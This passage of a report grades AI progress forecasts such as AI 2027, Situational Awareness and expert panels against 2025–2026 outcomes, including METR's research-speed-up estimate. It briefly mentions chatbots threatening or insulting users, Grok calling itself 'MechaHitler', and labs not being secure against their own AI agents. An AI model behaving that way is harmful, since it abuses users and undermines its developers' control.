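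He has a good reason to think Anthropic did this. More productive researchers get more out of each additional chip, so a sensible company moves chips to them. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute from its trend level, with AI's help unchanged, makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli expects experimental compute to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI labour does.

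His estimate of labour's contribution comes partly from the trade-offs at OpenAI. In Greenblatt's model, a labour uplift of about the size those answers imply makes overall progress only about 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. A sevenfold uplift makes it about 1.6 times as fast, which is close to what METR's attribution requires. But an uplift that large requires choices between AI and staff that Tadepalli does not find credible.

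Multiplying the smaller figure by the compute effect gives about 1.24 × 1.11, or 1.38. This would explain the estimate of 1.4 for all developers, but not the 1.9 for Anthropic alone. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic's labour uplift was higher than OpenAI's answers imply. Better training methods could account for some of the rest, or experimental compute might have more than doubled relative to its trend.

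Tadepalli's other piece of evidence is Google DeepMind's recent progress. Its new Gemini models compete with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, although he had assumed that its internal models were weaker and its research less automated. He argues that Google should have fallen further behind if help from internal models now determined who leads. This is weak evidence, because outsiders know little about Google's internal models and Tadepalli accepts that there is probably still a gap.

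METR starts from the expectation that a large acceleration is hard to produce. Improvements get harder to find, so labour and compute already have to keep growing just to maintain the old pace, and one of them must grow much faster to double it. METR saw Anthropic's training compute figures and ruled out compute as the explanation. It also knew how much staff were using AI and how quickly their reported uplift was rising, although it treated the Slack polls as very loose evidence. The public report doesn't give METR's other reasons for choosing 80%. METR may have seen something that answers Tadepalli's objection, but readers can't tell, and Anthropic dropped the check on compute allocation that would have addressed it most directly.

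The two sides may also be answering different questions, in which case both could be right about what happened at Anthropic. METR asks how fast Anthropic would be progressing if it couldn't use AI. If the company moved chips to experiments only because AI had made its researchers more productive, the resulting progress is due to AI under METR's definition. Tadepalli changes one input at a time and attributes the same progress to compute.

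Forecasts still depend on the difference, because a company can't keep moving chips to experiments forever. Dean projected that experiments' share of compute would rise almost sixfold by the end of 2027, and the share couldn't rise that much again. AI labour has no such limit, and better models can keep increasing it.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that anyone who accepts the acceleration but doubts that AI labour caused it needs another explanation, such as the same amount of research now producing more progress, as seems to have happened with reinforcement learning. He also concludes that AI labour has roughly doubled the pace without running short of compute, which is evidence against the severe bottleneck some economists expected. That conclusion holds only if Tadepalli is wrong, because if experimental compute also grew quickly, the audit provides little evidence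 about what AI labour can do when compute is scarce.

### Data that would decide the question

A monthly record of Anthropic's experimental compute since 2024 would help most. If the compute stayed close to trend after October 2025, Tadepalli's explanation would be wrong. If it rose to several times the trend, METR's 80% would be too high, unless METR is also counting compute that followed from the use of AI. Anthropic has such a record, and publishing it as an index, with the first month set to 100, would reveal less than publishing the absolute numbers.

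Anthropic could also run its own trial. It could give randomly chosen teams its newest models a month later than others, keep every team's compute the same, and have reviewers judge the results without knowing which teams had the new models. This would avoid much of the selection bias that made METR's follow-up unreliable, because an employer can decide who takes part and which projects count. The trial would slow the company's progress somewhat, and one month might be too short to show the effect on longer research projects.

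Asking Anthropic's researchers OpenAI's trade-off question would be much easier, ideally twice, once about going back to a late-2025 model and once about having no AI at all. Answers close to OpenAI's would be hard to reconcile with the Slack polls. If the median researcher would give up nine-tenths of the team's compute to keep the newest models, Tadepalli's strongest reason for doubting the twelvefold figure would disappear.

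## Scenarios graded prediction by prediction

Besides dating the speed-up of AI research, *AI 2027* gives figures for revenue, company valuations and China's share of computing power, and makes many statements without numbers. In February 2026 its developers reviewed their predictions for 2025 and tried to express the result as a single number. Others have since recalculated that number, and some have also graded the two older scenarios.

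### How the pace multiplier works

The number is a *pace multiplier*, the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are happening half as fast.

One way to calculate the pace of real progress relative to a scenario is to divide the time the scenario took to reach a point by the time the real world took. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June, after about two and a half months. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months. Dividing 2.5 by 6 gives about 0.42, close to the developers' figure of 0.44.

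The multiplier can also turn the scenario's later dates into new forecasts. In *AI 2027*, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence lasts from January to December 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, 21 months become 21/0.65, or about 32, and 33 months become about 51. AI Futures Project therefore gives a range from late 2027 to mid-2029. Other multipliers give these dates:

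| Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |

This assumes that the pace stays the same. The developers expected companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years, and when they allowed for this in the AI Futures Model, the range moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

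The calculation also lengthens the scenario's last stage from 12 months to 18. Measurements from 2025 offer little support for that, because the speed of the last stage depends on what happens once AIs do the research themselves. A company could be behind schedule until it automates coding, then either finish the remaining steps faster than in the scenario or get stuck.

### The February 2026 grading

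The developers graded 15 numerical predictions. AI Futures Project counted only what had happened by the end of 2025, which left out newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6. The main results were as follows:

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven predictions about compute | Various | On schedule, except perhaps the largest training run | Mostly about 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | About a fifth of the predicted gain |
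| 80% time horizon | A central trajectory | Slightly ahead | 1.04 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly above 1 |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October | 0.44 |
| Speed-up of AI software research | Well above the starting level | About the starting level | 0.17 |

The figure of 0.17 is easy to misread. After *AI 2027* came out, METR's first trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, and the forecasters decided they had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario.

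As an invented example, suppose a scenario starts with AI making research 1.2 times as fast and predicts 1.5 times by the end of the year. Later evidence suggests the true figures were 1.0 and 1.25. The speed-up then grew by 0.05 when measured from the scenario's starting point, which is 0.17 times the predicted growth of 0.3, but by 0.25 when measured from the corrected starting point, which is 0.83 times the predicted growth.

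When a reader was surprised by the low grade, one of the developers replied that it was "arguably" too harsh. The lower starting point put the real world behind the scenario by a fixed amount of time, but a pace multiplier treats that delay as one that keeps growing. At a pace of 0.17, full coding automation wouldn't arrive until 2035, which nobody involved believed.

By November the same measure had moved from behind the scenario to ahead of it. Lifland and colleagues estimated that, 19 months after publication, AI's acceleration of Anthropic's progress was five months ahead of the scenario, which implies a pace of 24/19, or about 1.3. Both the 0.17 and the 1.3 are based on people's estimates from surveys, trials and partly secret data, and nobody can observe the speed-up directly.

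The time-horizon grade depends on the baseline too. It would have been 0.66 instead of 1.04 if the developers had used the faulty curve from their website.

### Averaging predictions or categories

The developers got between 58% and 66% when they averaged by category, and described this as roughly 65%. Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The gap arises because seven of the predictions are about compute, where the scenario did well. Suppose all seven have a pace of 1, and four other categories contain two predictions each, all with a pace of 0.5. The average pace across predictions is then (7 + 4)/15, or 0.73, while the average across categories is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 0.6.

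AI Futures Project prefers categories because its forecasters' main uncertainty is how capable AI will be for a given amount of compute, and they can track capability directly. Categories also make statistical sense because chip production, data-centre spending and a company's share of the world's chips tend to rise together, so seven correct predictions about compute provide much less evidence than seven independent ones.

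Averaging by category causes a different problem, since one rough guess about the speed-up of research can count for as much as all seven compute measurements. Neither average is clearly correct, and the choice between them moves the forecast for full coding automation by eleven months. The same results give either 58%, which puts it in April 2028, or 84%, which puts it in May 2027. The developers published the individual grades in a spreadsheet, so readers can weight them as they like.

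When they could choose between averages, they usually chose the harsher one. The main exception was the time-horizon trajectory.

### The August revision

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). At a pace of 75%, their formula puts the Automated Coder in mid-2027. Kokotajlo noted that 60% would give early 2028.

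The formula counts from April 2025 to January 2027, although the scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March. An earlier date makes some sense because the Automated Coder is a slightly easier milestone, but counting to March would move the result from mid-2027 to about November. Kokotajlo gave the method little weight, and it moved his own forecast for the Automated Coder one month earlier.

Some of the rise since February comes from changes in what AI Futures Project graded. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions because they were old, which removed SWE-bench, one of the scenario's worst results, but also some of its better results on compute. It also stopped grading the leading Chinese company's computing power, for lack of data, and began to estimate the speed-up from public and internal AI models separately.

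Dropping expired predictions is reasonable in a running estimate of the speed of progress, because newer measurements already include earlier progress. But it is a bad way to measure how often a scenario was right, because a prediction that failed in 2025 should still count as a failure.

The biggest error in the August grading was about public salience, meaning how much AI is on people's minds. The survey the developers had chosen showed no increase. They suspected they had picked a poor measure, because AI seemed much more salient to them than a year earlier. A reader answered that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it, and the developers agreed that outsiders should trust the survey over their impression.

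Public salience probably shouldn't be in the average if the aim is to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive. It matters for judging the scenario as a story, but AI doesn't improve faster when more people talk about it. Leaving it out would have raised the multiplier and made the forecast date earlier.

### Revenue and valuation

The scenario's revenue predictions are among its clearest successes, although they were slightly too low. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025. Forecasters in a separate survey that year underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

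Annualised revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $500 million in September 2025 to more than $2.5 billion in figures that AI Futures Project cited in April 2026. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in all of 2026. Anthropic had nearly reached that figure by October, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's assessment of the scenario.

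Valuation lagged at first and then caught up quickly. A funding round at the end of February 2026 valued OpenAI at $840 billion, while the scenario has a valuation of $1 trillion in April. Assuming steady growth in both cases, OpenAI's pace was about 0.95 times the scenario's at the end of February, up from 0.44 in October. A private company's official valuation changes only when it raises money, so this ratio can double overnight without any change in the business.

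The scenario also doesn't specify which price to use for company valuations, and the choice can determine whether a prediction counts as a hit or a miss. In spring 2026 Lifland considered valuations about on schedule because private trading put both OpenAI and Anthropic above $1 trillion. A reader who trusted only official funding rounds thought the leading company was still well short.

### China and the lead among American companies

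In "China Wakes Up", the section of *AI 2027* set in mid-2026, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects and makes acquiring compute a high priority. In August, AI Futures Project called this section "more of a miss". The developers aren't experts on China, but they thought they would probably have heard of any consolidation.

AI 2027 did better on the size of the gap. It put China's best models about six months behind OpenBrain's, and a comparison based on the Epoch Capabilities Index put the real gap at about seven months. The forecasters also thought the scenario's figure of 12% for China's share of the world's AI compute was still reasonable, but this hardly counts as a success because they admitted they didn't have a good idea of the true figure.

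The race within the United States was much closer than the scenario's developers expected. The scenario puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, while the developers estimated the real lead at zero to two months. One reader objected that it no longer made sense to speak of a leader, since different companies were ahead in different areas, and asked which company the developers had in mind.

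This miss matters more than an average score would suggest, because much of the later story follows one company that is far enough ahead to decide whether to slow down. If three companies are within two months of each other, a decision by any one of them has less effect, and competition gives each more to lose by slowing down.

Security also lagged behind the scenario, in which OpenBrain can protect itself against criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees by mid-2026. The developers judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached that level, partly because neither was secure against its own AI agents, but acknowledged that the companies might be better at protecting the files that contain their models.

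### Predictions without numbers

The scenario's developers concluded in February that most of their qualitative predictions were on pace. They had predicted that companies would advertise agents as personal assistants but that few people would use them. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, fits this well. OpenAI's announcement showed it booking a trip, and it didn't become popular. The developers were also right that coding agents would change programming sooner than other agents changed other work. However, people gave agents instructions through workplace chat programs less often than the developers had expected.

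Some of the scenario's successes describe things that were already true when it came out. For example, it describes how a company trains a model to predict text, then to follow instructions, and then to obey a written specification of its behaviour. AI Futures Project conceded that this was already true at the time. Such passages help explain the story, but counting them as correct predictions makes the record look better than it is.

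Other predictions were too vague to grade reliably. The scenario says that companies update their models "frequently" by late 2025, which can be read in two ways. The developers counted this as correct because companies were releasing new versions more often. One reader took it to mean that models would learn from the news every day or week, and gave the prediction a B or B minus. A developer replied that the reader had the date wrong, because continual learning comes in early 2027 in the scenario.

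The evidence for several predictions was indirect. In the scenario, Agent-1 could give terrorists substantial help in making biological weapons. The developers considered real models on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their official risk levels for biology. But such a precaution is weak evidence that a company's model is dangerous. As a reader pointed out, Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards, and most of the underlying studies tested whether AI helps beginners.

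Another reader found an inconsistency between the two kinds of grading. The April 2025 graph gives Agent-1 an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month, far beyond any real model at the end of 2025. Yet the developers had graded statements about Agent-1 as mostly correct. Both grades are defensible because a weaker model can share many of Agent-1's traits, but for the same reason the qualitative grades are weak evidence about timing.

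At least one prediction about AI developers remains unresolved. The scenario says that AI companies no longer have incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened or insulted users without much provocation. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". However, a footnote limits the prediction to behaviour that users didn't encourage, and Grok's behaviour was partly a response to users and partly unprompted.

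AI Futures Project also posted its grading on LessWrong, a forum, where a commenter made a more general objection. Benchmarks and revenue can be measured, but nobody can grade a statement about whether a model is really honest until something goes wrong. The scenario's most serious warnings are about whether models are honest, so any score based on what people can check leaves them out.

### Outside checks on AI 2027

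Johannes Haus, a consultant in Hamburg, runs the most detailed independent tracker. In spring 2026 it had 53 predictions, each with one of six statuses:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

Haus reported that 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%, were confirmed, ahead or on track. Leaving out the predictions that weren't yet testable raises the share to 61%, and leaving out the "emerging" ones too raises it to 87%. If only the predictions that were confirmed or ahead count as successes, it falls to 32%.

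Haus's AI agents search for evidence every week and draft changes, and he approves every change of status himself. He also checks his judgements against outside sources, including the AI Futures Project's own grading. By December he had expanded the list to 66 hypotheses, and until a few weeks earlier he had estimated the overall pace at about 70%, according to Newsroom America. That is close to the AI Futures Project's figures, but the agreement is less convincing because he used its grading.

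In the spring, Haus thought dangers were arriving sooner than the capabilities behind them. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown security flaws about a year before the scenario has an AI with that ability. The distinction is partly a matter of labels, since finding security flaws is both a capability and a danger.

MIT Technology Review reached a different assessment in December, judging the scenario largely correct on revenue, electricity use, data-centre spending, coding and hacking, but much weaker on society. The stock market had not risen by 30%, and no protest against AI in Washington had drawn 10,000 people, although measures against data centres did well in the midterm elections. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that promised productivity gains hadn't appeared either.

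Kokotajlo told the magazine that the scenario felt "roughly on track" and that core capabilities were ahead of schedule. The magazine's findings mostly agree, though the successes it lists are largely about AI companies and their products. The predictions about everyone else depend on how voters, investors and employers react, and the developers had no trend lines for those reactions.

In March 2026 a reader posted another outside grade, produced entirely by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which put the pace at 70%, with a range of 60% to 80%. It gave credit for better computer use and higher revenue, but not for SWE-bench scores, because some of the answers were in models' training data. It started from the developers' 65% and adjusted that by a few points, so it adds little independent support to their grade.

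### Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner's essay has fewer predictions with exact dates, and its graders have mostly used verdicts instead of multipliers. The most recent assessment, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (mid-2026), graded eight major predictions. It marked three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. Claude did much of the research and drafting, while a person set the criteria and took responsibility for the grades.

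Three of the essay's predictions were on track: models would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, effective compute would keep growing by about one order of magnitude a year, and investment would accelerate towards a trillion dollars. Investment exceeded the essay's projections. The predictions of AGI by 2027 and a US government AGI project were still unresolved.

The grade for effective compute comes from Nathan Delisle's June 2025 audit, one year after the essay. Delisle found that the evidence roughly supported the predicted pace, with individual models up to half an OOM above or below the trend. Half an OOM is six months' growth in effective compute on Aschenbrenner's figures, so the audit isn't precise enough to show whether the forecast is on schedule or a few months early or late.

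Aschenbrenner's one clear miss on the scorecard is his prediction that open models, which anyone can download, would fade as American companies kept their methods secret. Instead, the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were three to six months behind the best closed models and much cheaper. A reader replied that the very best models were still closed and that investors clearly expected them to stay ahead. The scorecard's maintainer accepted that the margin wasn't huge. The prediction counts as a miss because the maintainer chose to grade what a careful reader in 2024 would have understood it to mean, and it would not count as one on a narrower reading.

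This scorecard states in advance what would change each verdict, and the others would benefit from doing the same. For example, the open-model prediction goes back to "open" if the gap exceeds about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. Such rules make it harder for a grader to change the criteria later.

An evaluation by Jamie Harris in March 2026 relied on AI even more. Harris wrote the prompts and shaped the presentation, Claude did the analysis, and Google's Gemini criticised it in two rounds. The evaluation rated revenue as Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, because he had sketched $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the most generous real figure was about $60 billion. A reader thought this was too harsh, since the error was less than a factor of two and three months remained, and Harris softened the wording.

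Another reader pointed out that the evaluation paid too little attention to the US-China arms race, which is central to the essay. Harris agreed and added a section on it. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* acknowledges that concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so scorecards tend to favour numerical predictions, on which Aschenbrenner did best, over strategic claims that may matter more.

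### What 2026 looks like

Kokotajlo's 2021 story has had the longest and least formal test. Collier reviewed it with him year by year in an interview, without a scoring rule, and called the predictions "frighteningly accurate".

His best predictions concern how people would build and use AI. For 2025 he predicted that researchers would lose interest in making models bigger and instead let them run for longer in "bureaucracies", groups of AIs that call on one another and check one another's work. Companies now sell very similar systems. He also correctly predicted when useful AI assistants would arrive, but the fight over chip exports to China began two years earlier than in his scenario.

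Kokotajlo's worst miss was predicting that AI-driven persuasion and censorship would split Americans into political camps with separate internets by 2026. He agreed that this had basically not happened, but said the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone having noticed. If so, no public evidence could count against the prediction. He also overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories, and the chip shortage he expected to ease in 2024 got worse.

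Some predictions came true for the wrong reasons. Kokotajlo expected companies to create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Companies mostly used mathematics, programming and web research instead. He also imagined assistants that play video games with their users, but later realised that processing so many images would cost far more than it earned.

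Collier suggested that he had overestimated how fast things change in the physical world. He disputed this, pointing out that he had predicted no self-driving cars and no effect on economic growth, and had underestimated how many people would use chatbots. But he accepted that his predictions were "insufficiently quantitative" to show exactly how wrong he had been about factories. The story deserves credit for describing AI agents well before they existed, but it provides no figure to compare with the 65% for *AI 2027*.

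### Short lead times

Most grades for *AI 2027* cover events less than a year and a half after its publication, and the February grade covers only nine months. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* found the scenario's mid-2025 predictions about one month late. That result is closer to a pace of 65% than it appears, because at a constant pace the delays start small and grow over time. At 65%, a prediction due at the end of June 2025, three months after publication, would come true about seven weeks late, while one due in December 2027 would come true almost 18 months late.

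Over such short periods, ordinary release schedules have a large effect on the grade. A result due after three months gets a pace of 0.75 if it arrives after four months and 0.6 if it arrives after five. If a company delays a launch by a few weeks, the grade can change, which then moves the forecast for superintelligence by almost a year.

People can also agree about these grades and still disagree about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone may expect AGI to take a long time because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, not because they expect slow progress on benchmarks. A multiplier of 1 would not change that person's mind. AIs taking over research as predicted would, but *AI 2027* mostly puts that in 2027.

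### Comparison with a simple trend line

A pace of 65% shows how far off the scenario was, but not whether simply extending existing trends would have done better. None of these gradings compares its overall score with that baseline.

The nearest equivalent is Benjamin Todd's review of his own forecasts. In March 2025, a few weeks before *AI 2027* appeared, he published figures for what AI would be capable of by the end of 2026 if trends continued. In October 2026, his review, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), reported that those forecasts had been too slow. Most of the benchmark predictions in *AI 2027* were too fast.

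Actual progress in time horizons can be compared directly with two trends that METR had published by then. On its November 2026 estimate, progress was 1.9 times as fast as the long-run trend and almost exactly as fast as the trend since 2024. It was about 0.7 times as fast as the scenario's central trajectory requires up to the end of 2026.

Extending the recent trend would have predicted this measure more accurately than the scenario did, but a forecaster in April 2025 had to decide whether to trust a trend based on only a few models. Forecasters faced a similar choice with revenue. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, according to AI Futures Project, while the scenario's leading company roughly triples its revenue during 2026.

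## Experts, superforecasters and company leaders scored on AI progress

Forecasting panels provide another baseline for judging the scenarios. Since late 2024, AI researchers, professional forecasters and members of the public have answered numerical questions about AI, some of which cover the same quantities as *AI 2027*.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025, with a new survey roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

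About 1,400 members of the public and 60 *superforecasters* receive the same questions. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They have a record of accuracy on geopolitics but don't necessarily know much about AI.

Many LEAP questions resolve on a published figure, such as the best score on a benchmark. Forecasters give a median and usually a range, and the institute reports the median of these medians for each group. Other questions resolve by a vote of the panel. For example, panelists predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average expert's answer was 23%.

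The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers, including titotal, objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. An expert certain that 23% of the panel will vote for "rapid" would give the same answer while thinking "rapid" has no chance of winning. The institute corrected its report. Nobody can score such questions before the vote, so the panel's record so far is based on its forecasts about benchmarks and money.

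### Forecasts for 2030 that came true in 2026

| LEAP question | Median forecasts | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score by the end of 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% by the end of 2025 |
| The same score by the end of 2030 | Experts 33% | At least 33% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
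| Year that the 80% horizon reaches eight hours | Experts 2030, superforecasters 2028, public 2037 | Probably autumn 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to reach a score of 90% by the end of 2030.

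LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports experts' forecasts from November and December 2025, and GPT-5.2 matched their 2030 forecast for the test soon after the survey closed. This result is uncertain because the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two. With so few problems, GPT-5.2's true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%, though even 15% is above what the experts expected for 2026. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight of the 15 problems.

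The time-horizon forecasts proved wrong fastest. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that the institute collected them between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The experts expected the horizon to roughly double over the next eight months, but on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. If horizons then doubled every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November, they reached eight hours about five months later.

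Todd, who is on the panel himself, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. The public clearly did worse than the experts on FrontierMath, but superforecasters came closest on the date of the eight-hour horizon.

In an earlier tournament, held in 2022, the institute asked 169 people about long-term risks to humanity, along with some shorter-term questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and subject experts equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, superforecasters especially, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The differences between the groups are small compared with the error they share.

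### The AI 2025 survey

The AI 2025 survey asked about a single year, and the deadlines for all its questions have passed. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, according to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). Epoch AI reports that most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, that most had some experience in AI but few had more than five years, and that half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

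| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

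The FrontierMath forecast looks remarkably accurate, partly because OpenAI announced o3 while people were still answering the survey. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and o3 scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

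People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate on one-year questions than those who expected it later, so scores on those questions are little help in deciding whose long-range date to trust.

### AI 2027 compared with the panels

*AI 2027* and the survey both overestimated progress on SWE-bench. On OSWorld, the scenario's forecast was a few months early, while the survey underestimated progress. The scenario's revenue forecast was much more accurate than the survey's, but it had the advantage of newer figures because it was published more than two months after the survey closed.

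The forecasts for 2026 are far apart. The scenario's central trajectory reaches an 80% time horizon of about 120 hours by the end of the year, while LEAP's experts expected 3.4 hours. If the time horizon kept growing at METR's latest rate from the September estimates of 7 to 27 hours, it would reach 15 to 58 hours by then. The scenario would then be two to eight times too high and the experts four to 17 times too low, although the experts were forecasting only eight months ahead and the scenario twenty.

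Neither *AI 2027* nor the expert median was a good forecast of 2026, and which was worse depends on an uncertain measurement. But a reader who chose the expert median over *AI 2027* would not have had a more accurate picture of that year.

### The mathematics that almost nobody expected

The largest error concerns famous unsolved problems. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Their median answer was about 2054, Todd reports.

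In September 2026, AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for over 90 years whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI set about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model to work on the problem, and after 88 hours they had proved that this can happen to a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force, according to 凤凰网's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (2026). GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to check the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, estimated that the work cost around $10 million.

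LEAP's experts were not as far off as the researchers, partly because their question also counted AI that "substantially" helped people. They gave such a result a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of them put the 2040 figure above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, had a median date of December 2035 in June 2026. That median comes from only 17 people, and the question requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so it may not resolve until long after the problem is solved.

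An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this result alone doesn't prove that LEAP's experts were badly calibrated. Together with the FrontierMath error, it is stronger evidence of poor calibration, although the two errors probably have the same cause. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas, and anyone who shared that expectation would have been wrong about both results.

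The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago, even his sceptical colleagues would have said it was time to panic if an AI solved a Millennium problem. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), he complains that whenever such an event happens now, people deny they ever doubted it would. The forecasters in these surveys recorded numerical predictions, so their earlier doubts can be checked.

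### Ajeya Cotra's ten tasks

Cotra came third in the AI 2025 survey, but her revenue forecast of $17 billion was far too low. She had multiplied the survey's outdated starting figure by nearly four. Applying the same multiple to the more current figure of $6.4 billion would have given about $24 billion, still a fifth too low. Her benchmark forecasts were mostly somewhat too optimistic.

In January 2026 she published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Besides a 24-hour time horizon, she predicted $110 billion in combined revenue for the same three companies by December, with an 80th percentile of $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic had almost reached her median by July. She also listed ten tasks, five that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five with about a 20% chance. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) reported how they stood:

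| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Task with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old: done | *Slay the Spire 2*, at the level of a top player: not done |
| Logistics | A child's birthday party: unclear | A wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute story: close | A film fit for a festival: not done |
| Designing games | A simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | A very good ten-hour text adventure: not done |
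| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | A paper for a top journal: arguably done |

The last entry is doubtful because AIs had found publishable proofs but might not explain them well enough to write the paper. Cotra judged that the tasks were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

Cotra's probabilities imply five successes by December, or about three by mid-August if they arrive evenly. Four had happened by then, counting the two doubtful ones. That matches the lower end of her estimate, but with ten tasks the difference could easily be luck. She delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, which gave different answers about the birthday party. One answered that an AI had probably organised a party without anyone documenting it. Cotra also warns that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier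 for AI.

### Forecasts halfway between two trends

Todd joined LEAP in August 2025. He predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which AI exceeded within months, and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro. He did better on time horizons, forecasting six hours for the end of 2026, about twice the panel's forecast. Only his forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of the year may prove too high.

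He traces his early errors to his doubts about whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, which often led him to put his forecast somewhere between the old trend and the new one. Time horizons show what goes wrong. The table starts from 15 minutes in February 2025 and extends two of METR's doubling times to the end of 2026:

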